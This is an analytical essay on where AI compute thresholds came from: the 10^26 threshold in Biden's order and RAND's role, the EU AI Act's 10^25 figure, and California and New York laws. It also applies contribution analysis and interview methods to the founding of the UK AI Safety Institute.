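The match is only weak evidence of copying, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose that drafters who copied from RAND had a 0.9 chance of writing 10^26 and drafters who chose for themselves had a 0.5 chance. The match would then raise the probability of copying from 50% to 64%. If the order had used the unusual unit Matheny used in April, which independent drafters might have had a 0.01 chance of choosing, the probability would have risen to 99%. Matheny switched to ordinary operations in June, which removed the detail that would have made his number easiest to trace.

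There is good evidence that some officials had the general idea before RAND testified. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, described the idea's history at a think-tank event in the administration's last weeks, transcribed in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He recalled that he, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire and others had been thinking about the role of computing power in AI when they worked on the October 2022 chip controls, before ChatGPT came out. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a later interview, also describes a small White House team that acted early on those controls.

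Buchanan's published work supports his recollection of having been right early. Before joining the government, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. That explains why the White House would be receptive to a compute threshold, but not who proposed 10^26, because export controls on chips require a limit for chips, not for training runs.

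The first two explanations could also both be true. Officials who thought computing power was important would naturally ask for drafts from people who agreed with them, and they already knew such people. The records obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House. Alstott had held the same title at the National Security Council as Buchanan, director for technology and national security. In that case, RAND wrote text that the officials already wanted, and may have saved them time without changing their minds.

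The order's wording is a poor guide to what those officials were thinking. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan at CSIS, pointed out that policymakers have to give the justifications the law requires but need not give all their reasons. The order had to refer to national defence for the Defense Production Act to apply, so someone worried mainly about losing control of AI would have had to write the same thing.

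The case for company influence is weaker, at least for the number. Microsoft proposed licences, which the order did not create, and OpenAI's leaders gave no figure. Company employees helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had the same number as the order, but it came after Matheny's testimony.

Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies and that RAND had close ties to them, including Matheny's seat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. The 10^26 threshold did spare companies at first. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, published in September 2024, reported that no publicly available model had reached it. (The article wrongly describes the threshold as operations per second, but it is the total for the whole training run.) But a duty that applies only to the largest developers is an unlikely way to protect them from smaller rivals.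 Clark estimated that a run of that size cost about $104 million on H100 chips, including an allowance for mistakes, and very few American companies had spent that much on one model.

Several sources support the idea that the drafters simply wanted a round number above the frontier. The people who wrote such rules told ABC News that the rules were an imperfect starting point for separating the best current systems from the next generation. Biden treated the number as temporary and told the Secretary of Commerce to replace it. The Understanding AI newsletter article *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* calls the number arbitrary. The memo's author chose 10^27 bit operations on the same principle, so this could explain RAND's number as well as the order's.

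The wish for a round number explains only the last step, from "somewhere above GPT-4" to 10^26. Somebody still had to persuade officials to measure models by compute and to make reporting compulsory. The voluntary commitments in July had identified the next generation of models without using a number, and officials could have done so again. The compute used for the leading models didn't determine the threshold either, since the European Union's AI Act, which negotiators agreed on less than six weeks after Biden signed the order, has a threshold of 10^25.

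### The idea, the people or RAND

RAND publicly proposed compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act in April 2023 and a trigger of 10^26 operations in June, so White House staff did not invent the threshold that autumn. RAND's spokesperson also acknowledged that the organization had made recommendations for the order. RAND's work therefore probably contributed to section 4.2. Whether the section would have been different without RAND depends on what would have replaced its work, and the answer varies between the three choices.

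The number was probably the easiest part to replace. If nobody at RAND had mentioned 10^26, drafters could have found it in *Frontier AI Regulation* or worked it out from estimates of GPT-4's size. The decision to use compute was somewhat harder to replace, but Buchanan and his colleagues already believed compute was important, and Muehlhauser's list shows that the idea had supporters outside RAND. RAND is most likely to have made a difference to the use of the Defense Production Act. Few people seem to have been proposing it in spring 2023, and without it the White House might have had to settle for another round of voluntary commitments.

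Even there, it is hard to separate RAND from the people who worked for it. If Matheny and Alstott had gone to a university after leaving the White House, they could have sent the same drafts to the same former colleagues. But RAND runs research centres for the federal government and had advised it for 75 years, which may have made officials more comfortable accepting outside text. It also paid Alstott and his colleagues while they wrote. No public evidence shows whether officials would have taken the drafts as seriously from Matheny and Alstott without RAND's backing, or from RAND staff they had never met.

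The best evidence would be the successive drafts of section 4.2, with their editors' names. If 10^26 first appeared in a file from RAND, that would strongly support RAND as its immediate source. If an internal White House draft from before April already had a compute trigger, RAND's testimony could not have been the trigger's origin. The drafts might also show who wrote the thresholds for clusters and biological models. Those thresholds are better evidence of where the text came from than 10^26, because fewer people would have arrived at them by chance. White House records from the Biden years open to freedom-of-information requests in January 2030 at the earliest, and officials can withhold some for longer. The Commerce Department's emails with RAND could come out sooner, since people can already request them.

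## The EU's 10^25 threshold and the laws that followed

The European Union's AI Act has a compute threshold ten times lower than the one in the US order. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that the model is an exception. If that argument fails, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attack. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

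Negotiators agreed on the Act on 8 December 2023, 39 days after Biden signed his order. The drafts show that they were already discussing a compute criterion before the order came out, so they did not take the idea from it, although they may well have borrowed the American number for a time.

### How compute entered the talks

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 put no specific duties on the developers of such models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each wrote their own version and then negotiated with the Commission.

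| Date (2023) | Text | Role of compute | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Parliament's position | A new AI Office would set thresholds for "large training runs" and monitor them | None |
| 17 October | Council Presidency's note | Presumption that a model is "very capable" | None |
| 30 October | US executive order | Compulsory reports | 10^26 |
| 28 November | Council Presidency's draft | Presumption of "high-impact capabilities" | 10^26 |
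| 6 December | Compromise draft | The same presumption | 10^25 |
| 8 December | Political agreement | The same presumption | 10^25 |

Parliament's plan for large training runs, quoted by Bas in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, attached no extra duties to them. But Parliament confirmed the plan eight days before Matheny of RAND suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations to a House committee, so the Europeans were considering thresholds of this kind before that number was in circulation.

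Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, gave compute its legal role in a note to the other governments, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Spain wanted heavier duties for models beyond the state of the art. It explained that researchers used training compute as a proxy because nobody had good tools for measuring such capabilities. It suggested a threshold at the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025. A developer above it would have to notify the AI Office but could contest the presumption that its model belonged in this category, and the office could add models below the threshold in exceptional cases. All of this survives in the Act. The note was written 13 days before Biden signed the order, but its drafters could still have heard about the American plans in private or read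 RAND's testimony.

It is less clear who first proposed the criterion. The idea may have come from Commission staff, since officials had prepared the Spanish note "at technical level" and Kutterer (2024) reports in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that an unpublished Commission text also guided the final deal. Outside advocates had pressed for stricter rules for the most capable models. The think tank The Future Society published a detailed plan in *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) three weeks before the Spanish note, but according to Bas, its staff favoured testing how well models generalise across tasks. They may have helped win the argument for a separate tier without supplying the compute criterion.

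At least one leading company opposed the threshold. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a lobbying paper from October 2023, argued that better algorithms and data can produce the same performance with less compute. Google wanted regulators to test what models do, as they crash-test cars, but admitted that few agreed tests existed.

### From nothing to 10^26 to 10^25

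In November the talks nearly collapsed. France and Germany wanted to drop binding rules for these models, arguing that the rules would hurt European companies such as Mistral, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a member of Parliament, recalled in IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* that he would have put the chance of success at "maybe 0% or 10%" that day. On 19 November the Commission circulated a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes this compromise as the basis for the rest of the talks.

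Nine days later, the Council Presidency's draft, another *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), included the American number, misprinted as "10~26". The drafters could have taken it from Biden's order or from *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had suggested it in July. They could also have worked it out themselves, since the best models of 2024 and 2025 would reach it with only about five times GPT-4's compute.

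The timing suggests that the European drafters drew on Biden's order rather than the research literature. The figure of 10^26 had been in the literature since July, but the October note gave no figure, and the drafters added one within a month of Biden signing the order. The wording is weak evidence against this, because the order specifies "integer or floating-point operations" and sets a separate threshold for biological models, while the European draft does neither.

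The EU's officials were certainly borrowing from other texts. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), the draft of 6 December, refers to "international approaches" and lists the dangers these had identified, including models that copy themselves and an event that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Nearly the same list, including that phrase, appears in the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries published on the day Biden signed his order. Much of the G7's list in turn repeats the White House's voluntary commitments from July. The EU takes part in the G7, so its officials already had the code. The fact that they copied the list makes it more plausible, though it doesn't prove, that they also copied the number.

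By 6 December the number had fallen to 10^25. Another change in the same draft suggests why. In the November version, a model could also qualify through its reach, which the drafters presumed if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. That would probably have caught GPT-4 regardless of its compute. The December draft no longer has this route, although a stray cross-reference to it remains. (Kutterer found the user count in a version from the next day, as one of several things the Commission could consider.)

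Without the user test, a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-4 and every other model publicly known at the time. That would have contradicted the drafters' definition of high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Bas, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations and the next largest model, Google's PaLM 2, at 7.3 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 falls between them.

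The Commission's explanation is similar. Three days after the deal, an official told reporters that negotiators had chosen 10^25 to capture the frontier models of the day, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. The Commission also maintained that negotiators had not discussed whether the threshold would cover GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. That may be true of the final 38-hour session, since the number was already in the draft. But nobody can set a threshold to capture frontier models without some idea of which models those are, and officials had a reason to avoid naming companies, since they wanted to show that the rules did not single any out.

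The EU could also have chosen a lower threshold. Bas proposed 10^24, which would have covered about ten models from seven developers. Bas cited the American threshold but still recommended a number a hundred times smaller. Hacker (2023), in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, also wanted 10^24, so that the rules would cover GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude. Governments already worried about Mistral would probably have resisted 10^24.

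A separate choice to cover models like GPT-4 is therefore the best explanation for the final number. The idea of using compute came from researchers, and the American order probably influenced the draft for a week or more. The drafts do not show who asked for the reduction. The text of 6 December marks its changes against an earlier Commission version, which suggests the Commission was keeping the working draft. But its staff could have been entering a number that Parliament had demanded. The intermediate versions, starting with the one of 19 November, would show when the figure changed, and negotiators' notes might show who wanted the change.

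### The number in later laws

American states kept Biden's number even after Trump revoked the order.

| Text | What happened | Compute trigger | Additional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Training cost above $100 million |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties |
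| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Signed in December 2025, with amendments agreed | 10^26 computational operations, "e.g., integer or floating-point operations" | Training cost above $100 million |

The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is better evidence of borrowing than the number. Matheny referred only to operations, and *Frontier AI Regulation* used FLOP. The longer phrase appears in Biden's order and in all three state texts, so the state drafters almost certainly worked from the order or from one another's texts. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills and could have taken the definition in the 2025 bill from his earlier one.

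Later drafters can therefore take a number from a law without knowing who first suggested it. A figure RAND proposed in June 2023 is now in Californian law, but RAND changed that law only if its proposal influenced the number in the order and the order influenced the number in California's law. If the chances of these were, say, 30% and 70%, the chance of both would be 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%. Each further round of copying adds another uncertain step. The state laws also can't count as independent support for 10^26, because their drafters had already seen that number.

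The threshold is even weaker evidence of why the laws passed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same compute threshold but lighter duties. AI safety organisations helped to promote both bills, and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the first. These organisations may have influenced the duties, or whether there was a bill at all, even if everyone involved took the threshold from an existing text.

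A shared number doesn't always show that one law borrowed from another. In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission used 10^23 operations as a marker of whether a model is general-purpose. Biden's order used the same figure for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but this is probably a coincidence. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the Commission's earlier draft used 10^22. The 10^23 figure more likely came from the December 2023 compromise draft, which suggested that models with at least a billion parameters can be general-purpose. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, or fragment of text. For a model with a billion parameters, 10^23 operations corresponds to about 17 trillion tokens, a very large but realistic training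 set.

People from the research community stayed involved after the law passed. The Commission's research centre published *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study of how to apply the thresholds. It was co-written by Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, whose estimates Bas had used to place GPT-4. Such advisers could affect how the threshold works in practice even if they had no part in choosing 10^25.

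### What the thresholds catch

Clark estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $104 million, and put the cost of a 10^25 run at about $10.4 million. The larger run needs 34.7 million hours on an H100 chip, which comes to $69.4 million at $2 an hour. Clark added 50% for bugs and failed attempts. On these figures, a company that avoided such problems could exceed SB 1047's compute threshold without being covered by the bill, because it would have spent less than $100 million. Falling chip prices would have pushed its costs further below that amount.

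Clark predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected, since many had already spent $10 million on a training run. He guessed that one of Mistral's models was above the threshold. In 2025 an official told the law firm Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models probably exceeded it. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* notes that the Commission's guidelines call training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present.

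The American threshold could have the opposite problem and miss capable models. DeepSeek's results support Google's objection from 2023. Bas also cites estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of language performance every 5 to 13 months. At those rates, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take between 5 × 10^23 and 1.3 × 10^25 by December 2026.

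SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on the risks and uses of each new "frontier model", which it defines by the 10^26 threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would need no such report, however capable it was. The EU presumes that the same model poses systemic risk, because negotiators lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 at a late stage. The person who asked for that change may have had more practical influence than whoever first wrote 10^26, and is much harder to identify.

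A law can also cover a company without changing what it does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing safety frameworks and test results before any of these duties applied. For them, the laws may mainly make it harder to stop. A company that published its first framework only when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would be better evidence that the laws changed behaviour. So would a cluster of training runs just below 10^25 or 10^26, which would suggest that developers were planning around the rules. A single model below a threshold is not evidence of avoidance, since better algorithms also reduce the need for compute.

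## Contribution analysis: building and testing a claim of influence

Influence on the creation of the UK's AI Safety Institute is harder to trace than influence on a number such as 10^26, which an analyst can follow from one draft to the next. The government launched the institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Several groups had suggested something like it, ministers had more than one reason to want it, and much of the persuasion probably happened in conversation.

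Evaluators often use contribution analysis for cases like this. John Mayne, who worked with Canada's auditor-general, introduced it in 1999. According to Nielsen and Lemire's *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (2026), he first wanted to get more use out of performance data that agencies already held, and only later offered the method as an alternative to experiments for judging complicated programmes.

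Mayne assumed that a programme seldom produces a large social change alone. It works as part of a "causal package" with other people's efforts and favourable conditions. The evaluator tries to establish whether the package was enough, or probably enough, to bring about the result, and whether the programme was an essential part of it. This test applies Mackie's INUS condition. According to BetterEvaluation's *Contribution analysis*, the method can support a conclusion that a programme made an important difference, but it cannot measure how much of the result the programme caused.

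In *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, Befani and Mayne set four conditions for concluding that a programme contributed to a result. The account of how the programme works (its "theory of change") must be plausible. Staff must have carried out the programme as planned, and evidence must confirm each step from their work to the result. The evaluator must also either show that other influences mattered little or include them among the causes that together produced the result.

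### The six steps applied to the UK institute

Step 1 is to define the attribution problem. The outcome to explain here is that in November 2023 the UK government set up a lasting public body whose main job was to test advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. This outcome doesn't cover whether the institute had access to the models. Companies had promised access in June 2023, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet let the institute test models before release.

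The evaluator also checks at this stage whether a large contribution is plausible. A few dozen researchers and advisers could well have influenced what the new body did, but they are a less likely explanation for why ministers wanted an AI policy at all, a few months after ChatGPT came out. In *Contribution analysis*, Delahais recommends starting from the change and working backwards, so that the evaluator weighs the programme against everything else that might have produced the change.

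Step 2 is to write out the theory of change and its risks. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, by Kane, Levine and colleagues, adapts the method to advocacy and adds rival explanations to this step.

| Channel | Claim | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Research on testing models for dangerous capabilities gave the institute its main job | AI companies promoted testing as a mild alternative to regulation, or officials copied the testing of drugs and cars |
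| People | Matt Clifford, an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, and Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's AI taskforce, turned the government towards safety and recruited the staff | Sunak had already made up his mind, and another capable chair would have done the same |
| Institution | The taskforce's budget, staff and promised access to models made a permanent institute possible | Sunak needed an announcement for his AI summit and would have created a body anyway |

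The taskforce is the institution in the last row because the institute itself is the outcome, and an outcome cannot be its own cause.

Step 3 is to gather the existing evidence, which in this case is mostly a sequence of public events.

| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI released GPT-4, which the non-profit Alignment Research Center had tested for dangerous abilities |
| 24 April | The government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, to build up national AI capability and encourage safe use |
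| 24 May | Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Late May | Toby Shevlane and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities |
| 12 June | Sunak said the three companies would give the government early or priority access to models, partly to help build better evaluations |
| 18 June | The government named Hogarth as chair of the taskforce |
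| 7 September | The taskforce announced its advisory board and a partnership with the Alignment Research Center's testing team |
| 26 October | Sunak announced the institute |
| 2 November | The government launched it at the Bletchley Park summit |

Step 4 is to assemble a contribution story and look for its weaknesses. The obvious story is that researchers proposed testing, advisers took the proposal to Sunak, and Hogarth's taskforce grew into the institute. The dates weaken this story. An evaluator can discard an explanation if the change came before the supposed cause. Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019) call this check "chronicle consistency" in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects*. Hogarth became chair after the government had found the money and after Sunak had mentioned evaluations, so his work as chair explains neither. He may have given advice earlier, though,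 and in April he had published a widely read essay about the dangers of racing to build powerful AI.

The dates also limit how much influence can be credited to the idea. In April the government described the taskforce largely as a way to build national capability, so research on dangerous capabilities is a poor explanation for the original £100 million. It better explains the later change of purpose, because by mid-June Sunak was talking about safety research and evaluations. However, the link between the research and that change is the weakest part of the causal account.

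Step 5 is to look for new evidence on the weak links. The institute's launch document listed the risk of humans losing control of AI among its priorities for testing. Officials who were copying drug or car safety would probably not have included that risk, so its inclusion is evidence against that rival explanation. It is much weaker evidence against the explanation that credits the companies, because employees of all three were among Shevlane's co-authors.

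The idea's influence is also hard to separate from that of the paper's co-authors, because the taskforce was hiring and consulting some of them when it adopted the idea. Yoshua Bengio joined the taskforce's advisory board, as did Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jade Leung joined its staff.

Other proposals show that the idea had substitutes and was not enough by itself. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called for a national laboratory to research and test safe AI. Whittlestone and Clark had argued in 2021 that governments should measure AI systems themselves, but no institute followed for two years.

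To judge the taskforce's influence, it is useful to compare Britain with the United States. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute within an existing standards agency, with no comparable taskforce behind it. A government could evidently announce an institute without a taskforce. But the two governments knew about each other's plans, so the American case is weak evidence of what Britain would have done alone.

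Step 6 is to revise the story. By April 2023 the government wanted an AI body, mainly to build national capability. Between April and June, researchers and company leaders who shared the idea of testing for dangerous capabilities probably helped turn that body towards safety. Hogarth and his colleagues then hired people who could do the testing, and the summit gave Sunak a reason to announce something permanent that autumn.

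The claim for the taskforce is the best supported, because the institute took over its chair, staff and work. The claim for the idea is probable, although it is unclear how the idea reached Sunak. The claim for the people is well supported for recruitment but weak for the decision to test models, because the public record shows which posts Clifford held but not what he advised. Drafts of the June speech and the correspondence about access would be the best further evidence, and evaluators who obtained them would return to Step 4.

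### Adding tests and confidence levels

Mayne's steps include confirming each link but don't specify what counts as confirmation. Befani and Mayne used process tracing to fill this gap. In their invented example, girls' test scores rise after a programme trains teachers to support them better, but a local garment factory that employed many of the girls has also closed.

The evaluator first applies a hoop test to the training (did many teachers attend?) and then a smoking-gun test (do girls describe the specific changes the training recommended?). The evaluator applies the same tests to the factory closure, since it could also have helped, and then tests the whole package against other explanations. In the example, one part of the training worked only because the closure had given girls time to study.

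Befani and Mayne also recommend describing the causal story in detail, because a long chain of independent events is unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose a story has four independent steps, and the probability of finding each one is 0.8 if the story is true and 0.5 if it is false. Finding all four gives a likelihood ratio of (0.8/0.5)⁴, or about 6.6, which raises confidence in the story from 50% to 87%.

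That calculation holds only if the steps are independent. If Sunak's wish for a successful summit would have led him to seek access, hire researchers, appoint advisers and announce an institute, the probability of all four happening without any influence from safety research might be 0.3. The ratio then falls to about 1.4 and confidence to 58%. A more detailed story is also less likely to be true in the first place, so the starting figure should be lower.

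Contribution tracing goes further by having the evaluator state a specific claim and a numerical starting level of confidence in it, then updating that confidence with Bayes' rule. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) demonstrated the method on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana, which Oxfam had already evaluated with ordinary process tracing. In her 2021 report for EBA, a Swedish committee that studies aid, Befani recalls that she and her colleagues later attached verbal descriptions to ranges of confidence. An evaluator might describe 85% to 95% as "high confidence".

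Such a label means little unless the report also names the rival explanation. In the British case, suppose that the launch document had a 70% chance of mentioning loss of control if safety research had influenced the institute's job, and a 10% chance if officials had copied other industries. Finding the mention would raise confidence in the research's influence from 50% to 88%. If the rival explanation were instead that companies had promoted testing, the chance of a mention under that explanation might be 60%, and confidence would rise only to 54%.

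*Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, which compares three applications in international development, favours a "middle path" of evidence tests and written scoring guides over the extra work of formal updating.

A published evaluation used contribution analysis to test whether research by two centres had helped make forest management more sustainable in six Congo Basin countries, a question much like those about AI safety's influence. According to BetterEvaluation's summary, the evaluators set out five possible routes of influence, interviewed 65 people, reviewed 130 documents and did three case studies. They found that the centres had contributed most through national management standards, which determine how the rules work in practice, and through the criteria for certifying timber companies. The AI safety equivalents would be testing protocols and technical guidance, which attract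 less attention than laws. The evaluators identified the main routes of influence but did not calculate what share of the improvement was due to research.

### The funder's story

Evaluators often work for the organisation whose influence they are judging, and contribution analysis gives them many chances to favour it, because they choose the theory of change, the links to test and the rival explanations to take seriously. *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) discusses several ways evaluators fall into confirmation bias even when they use formal tests.

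Unequal effort can produce this bias even if everyone is honest. Ton and colleagues admit that evaluators often can't spend as much time on each rival explanation as on the programme. Suppose each search has a 40% chance of finding a trace of the explanation it is testing. An evaluator who makes ten searches for the programme's influence and two for a rival's will find, on average, four traces of the first and fewer than one of the second, even though the two explanations are equally well supported.

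Testimony has a similar problem. Befani and Mayne point out that praise from someone with a stake in a project is weak evidence. Mayne replied to critics in 2019 that stakeholders' opinions are not central to the method and that a robust theory of change guards against bias. The second defence is only partly convincing, because a detailed and logical theory can still be wrong, and the funder may have written it.

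Delahais describes an evaluation for a foundation that supports life-science research. The foundation's managers already believed its contribution could be significant. The evaluators found eight kinds of contribution, including long-term funding that made projects more credible to other funders. They also found that the foundation made more difference when it supported research teams than when it supported institutions, which they attributed to its choice of researchers and its trust in them. That comparison would be useful to a funder of AI safety, but it would be more persuasive if the evaluators had also studied similar teams that the foundation had turned down.

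Many evaluators also skip steps. *Tools and Tips* (2021), by Itad, a consultancy with experience of evaluating advocacy, reports that Itad's staff had not managed to carry out all six steps fully or in order. When they asked a conference audience whether anyone else had, no one raised a hand. Nielsen and Lemire, who reviewed 53 publications on the method, repeat another scholar's suspicion that some evaluations use it in name only. They propose quality standards that would require evaluators to justify their choice of links and test rival explanations systematically. Readers can check an evaluation more quickly by looking for a rival explanation that the evaluators tested seriously and a claim that they dropped.

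### Ranking causes that were all necessary

Even an unbiased contribution analysis may produce only a list of the factors that contributed. The British institute, for example, needed an idea of what to test, people able to run the tests, money, companies willing to share models and a prime minister who cared. Someone deciding what to fund will want to know which of these mattered most.

Ton and colleagues warn that updating confidence in a claim does not normally indicate the size of an effect. An evaluator could be 99% sure that a junior official corrected a typing error in the launch document and only 60% sure that Clifford persuaded Sunak to take AI risk seriously, even though the second would be the larger contribution.

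Oxfam's *Process Tracing*, a draft protocol for evaluating its campaigns, ends by giving the campaign a "contribution score" for each outcome. Such scores can be tested on a case whose structure is known. In structure A, the clause fails if the idea, the person or the institution is missing, so scores based on necessity should be equal for all three. An evaluator who gives the person 5 and the idea 3 must be measuring something else, such as effort or visibility. Two evaluators could also score the same case separately. Agreement would show that the scale was reliable, though both evaluators might be impressed by the same visible people.

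Scores are more useful when there are many cases. In an evaluation of a business programme in Ethiopia, Ton and colleagues asked firms how much they had changed and how much influence the programme had had. They combined the answers into scores and used them in a regression to estimate the change in profits associated with better services. They made a second estimate by comparing supported firms with unsupported ones. They could check the two estimates against each other because there were many firms, whereas there is only one British AI Safety Institute.

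Mayne (2019), in *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, doubted that the question had a quantitative answer. He suggested that evaluators first decide what they mean by importance, and offered four possible meanings. These give different results when applied to the institute.

| Meaning of importance | What comes first | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived influence | Probably the people, since Hogarth and Clifford were the most visible | Quiet contributors score too low |
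| Role played | No clear order: the idea defined the job, the taskforce supplied the means and Sunak decided | Different roles have no common scale |
| Money spent | The taskforce, with £100 million | Ideas are cheap to write down, so they nearly always lose |
| Constraint removed | Perhaps access to models, which only the companies could give | Requires knowing what was blocking progress |

A fifth approach ranks necessary causes by how close each came to being sufficient. The political scientist James Mahoney and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2009. If an outcome never happens without a certain cause, then:

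chance of the outcome when the cause is present = frequency of the outcome ÷ frequency of the cause

Rarer causes rank higher. Oxygen is necessary for every house fire but present in every house, so it ranks below a dropped match. In the earlier example of 100 campaigns, 90 had a good proposal, 10 had a skilled advocate and nine succeeded. Advocates score 9/10 and proposals 9/90, so advocates rank higher.

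This formula gives a definite ranking, but like the analysis of variance it measures scarcity, and it gives ideas especially low scores. Researchers usually publish an idea so that others can copy it, but the formula penalises ideas that are easy to copy. By early November 2023, roughly 190 governments could have read Shevlane's paper and two had announced institutes, so the idea scores about 1%. Had the researchers shown it only to those two governments, it would have scored 100% with the same influence in London and Washington.

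Befani and Mayne think evaluators can compare pathways that operated independently, but consider it futile to separate factors that worked only in combination. Ton and colleagues similarly suggest assessing tightly connected programmes as one. On that principle, Hogarth and the taskforce are probably best assessed together, because he had little to lead without its budget and it needed someone to recruit researchers.

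Evaluators can also ask how much later the institute would have started without each contribution. Other proposals could have replaced the one to test models, including the Tony Blair Institute's proposal for a laboratory. The taskforce would have been harder to replace because it had spent months hiring before the institute launched. The American institute had no such head start and did not get a director until February 2024. This suggests the taskforce saved Britain at least a few months, though the American delay may have had other causes.

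## What interviews with policymakers can and cannot show

Dated drafts cannot show what Matt Clifford advised Rishi Sunak, or who pushed to lower the EU's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25. The people who took part may be able to say, but they may also have forgotten or have reasons to give a self-serving account, so an analyst has to plan interviews with these likely errors in mind.

### What only the participants know

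The published text of Biden's order contains one threshold for general-purpose models. Only the people involved could say whether somebody proposed 10^25 and lost the argument, or whether the White House nearly settled for another round of voluntary commitments. They would also know whom they called when they got stuck, and whether they had read *Frontier AI Regulation* or only heard of it.

Interviewers can also ask what an official would have done without a particular memo, but the official can only guess. It is better to ask for facts that help answer that question, such as whether the office had a rival draft, whether a lawyer had already approved another legal route, and whom the official would have called next.

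Some participants have already spoken on the record. A week after the Bletchley Park summit, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior civil servant. Their memories were fresh, but they testified in the same session, so each could hear the other's answers. Laura Caroli, who led the technical negotiations on the AI Act for one of Parliament's two chief negotiators, discussed the talks in IAPP's *Inside the EU AI Act negotiations*. Her role would make her a good person to ask about the change to 10^25.

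### Whom to ask, and in what order

A sound interview study starts with a decision and then identifies the people involved in it. For section 4.2 of the order, the analyst would list the people who drafted it, the lawyers who checked its use of the Defense Production Act, the Commerce Department staff who would have to collect the reports, and the senior officials who could have removed the section. The analyst would then ask all of them for interviews, whether or not any think tank knows them.

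The interview list should include career officials, who often outlast the administration they served and have less stake in its reputation. It should also include people who opposed the clause. They tend to remember whom they were arguing against, although they may exaggerate an organisation's role to discredit the result.

The easier way to find interviewees is snowball sampling, in which each interviewee suggests the next. *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study of how to govern AI-generated media, found its ten policymakers this way. The method can work well for collecting opinions from hard-to-reach people, but it measures influence poorly. Suppose 20 people worked on a decision and a think tank had helped five of them. An analyst who starts at the think tank and follows its referrals may meet only those five and conclude that everyone relied on the think tank.

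A similar problem arises when researchers choose interviewees for convenience. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, Dür (2008) warns that researchers often interview whoever is most available. In Brussels, that usually means European Commission officials, who may have a stake in one version of events.

The interviewer should ask for the sequence of events before naming any organisation. An official who brings up RAND unprompted when asked "How did the reporting duty get into the draft?" gives better evidence than one who only agrees that RAND was important. The interviewer should then ask for documents, such as a calendar entry or a marked-up draft. An official who cannot hand over an email may still remember its sender and rough date, which would make a freedom-of-information request to the Commerce Department much easier to write.

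Officials' accounts are stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose an official is three times as likely to describe a RAND draft if RAND supplied the text than if it didn't. If the probability that it did was 50% before the interviews, one account raises it to 75%, and a second, independent account raises it to 90%. If the second official is only repeating what Politico reported, the probability stays at 75%. Interviewers should therefore ask each official how they know what they describe.

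### The errors and their direction

| Error | Who tends to make it | Effect on the analyst's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming credit | Advocates with members or donors to impress | Outside influence looks too large |
| Playing down success | Advocates who fear a backlash | Outside influence looks too small |
| Denying outside help | Officials who want to look independent | Outside influence looks too small |
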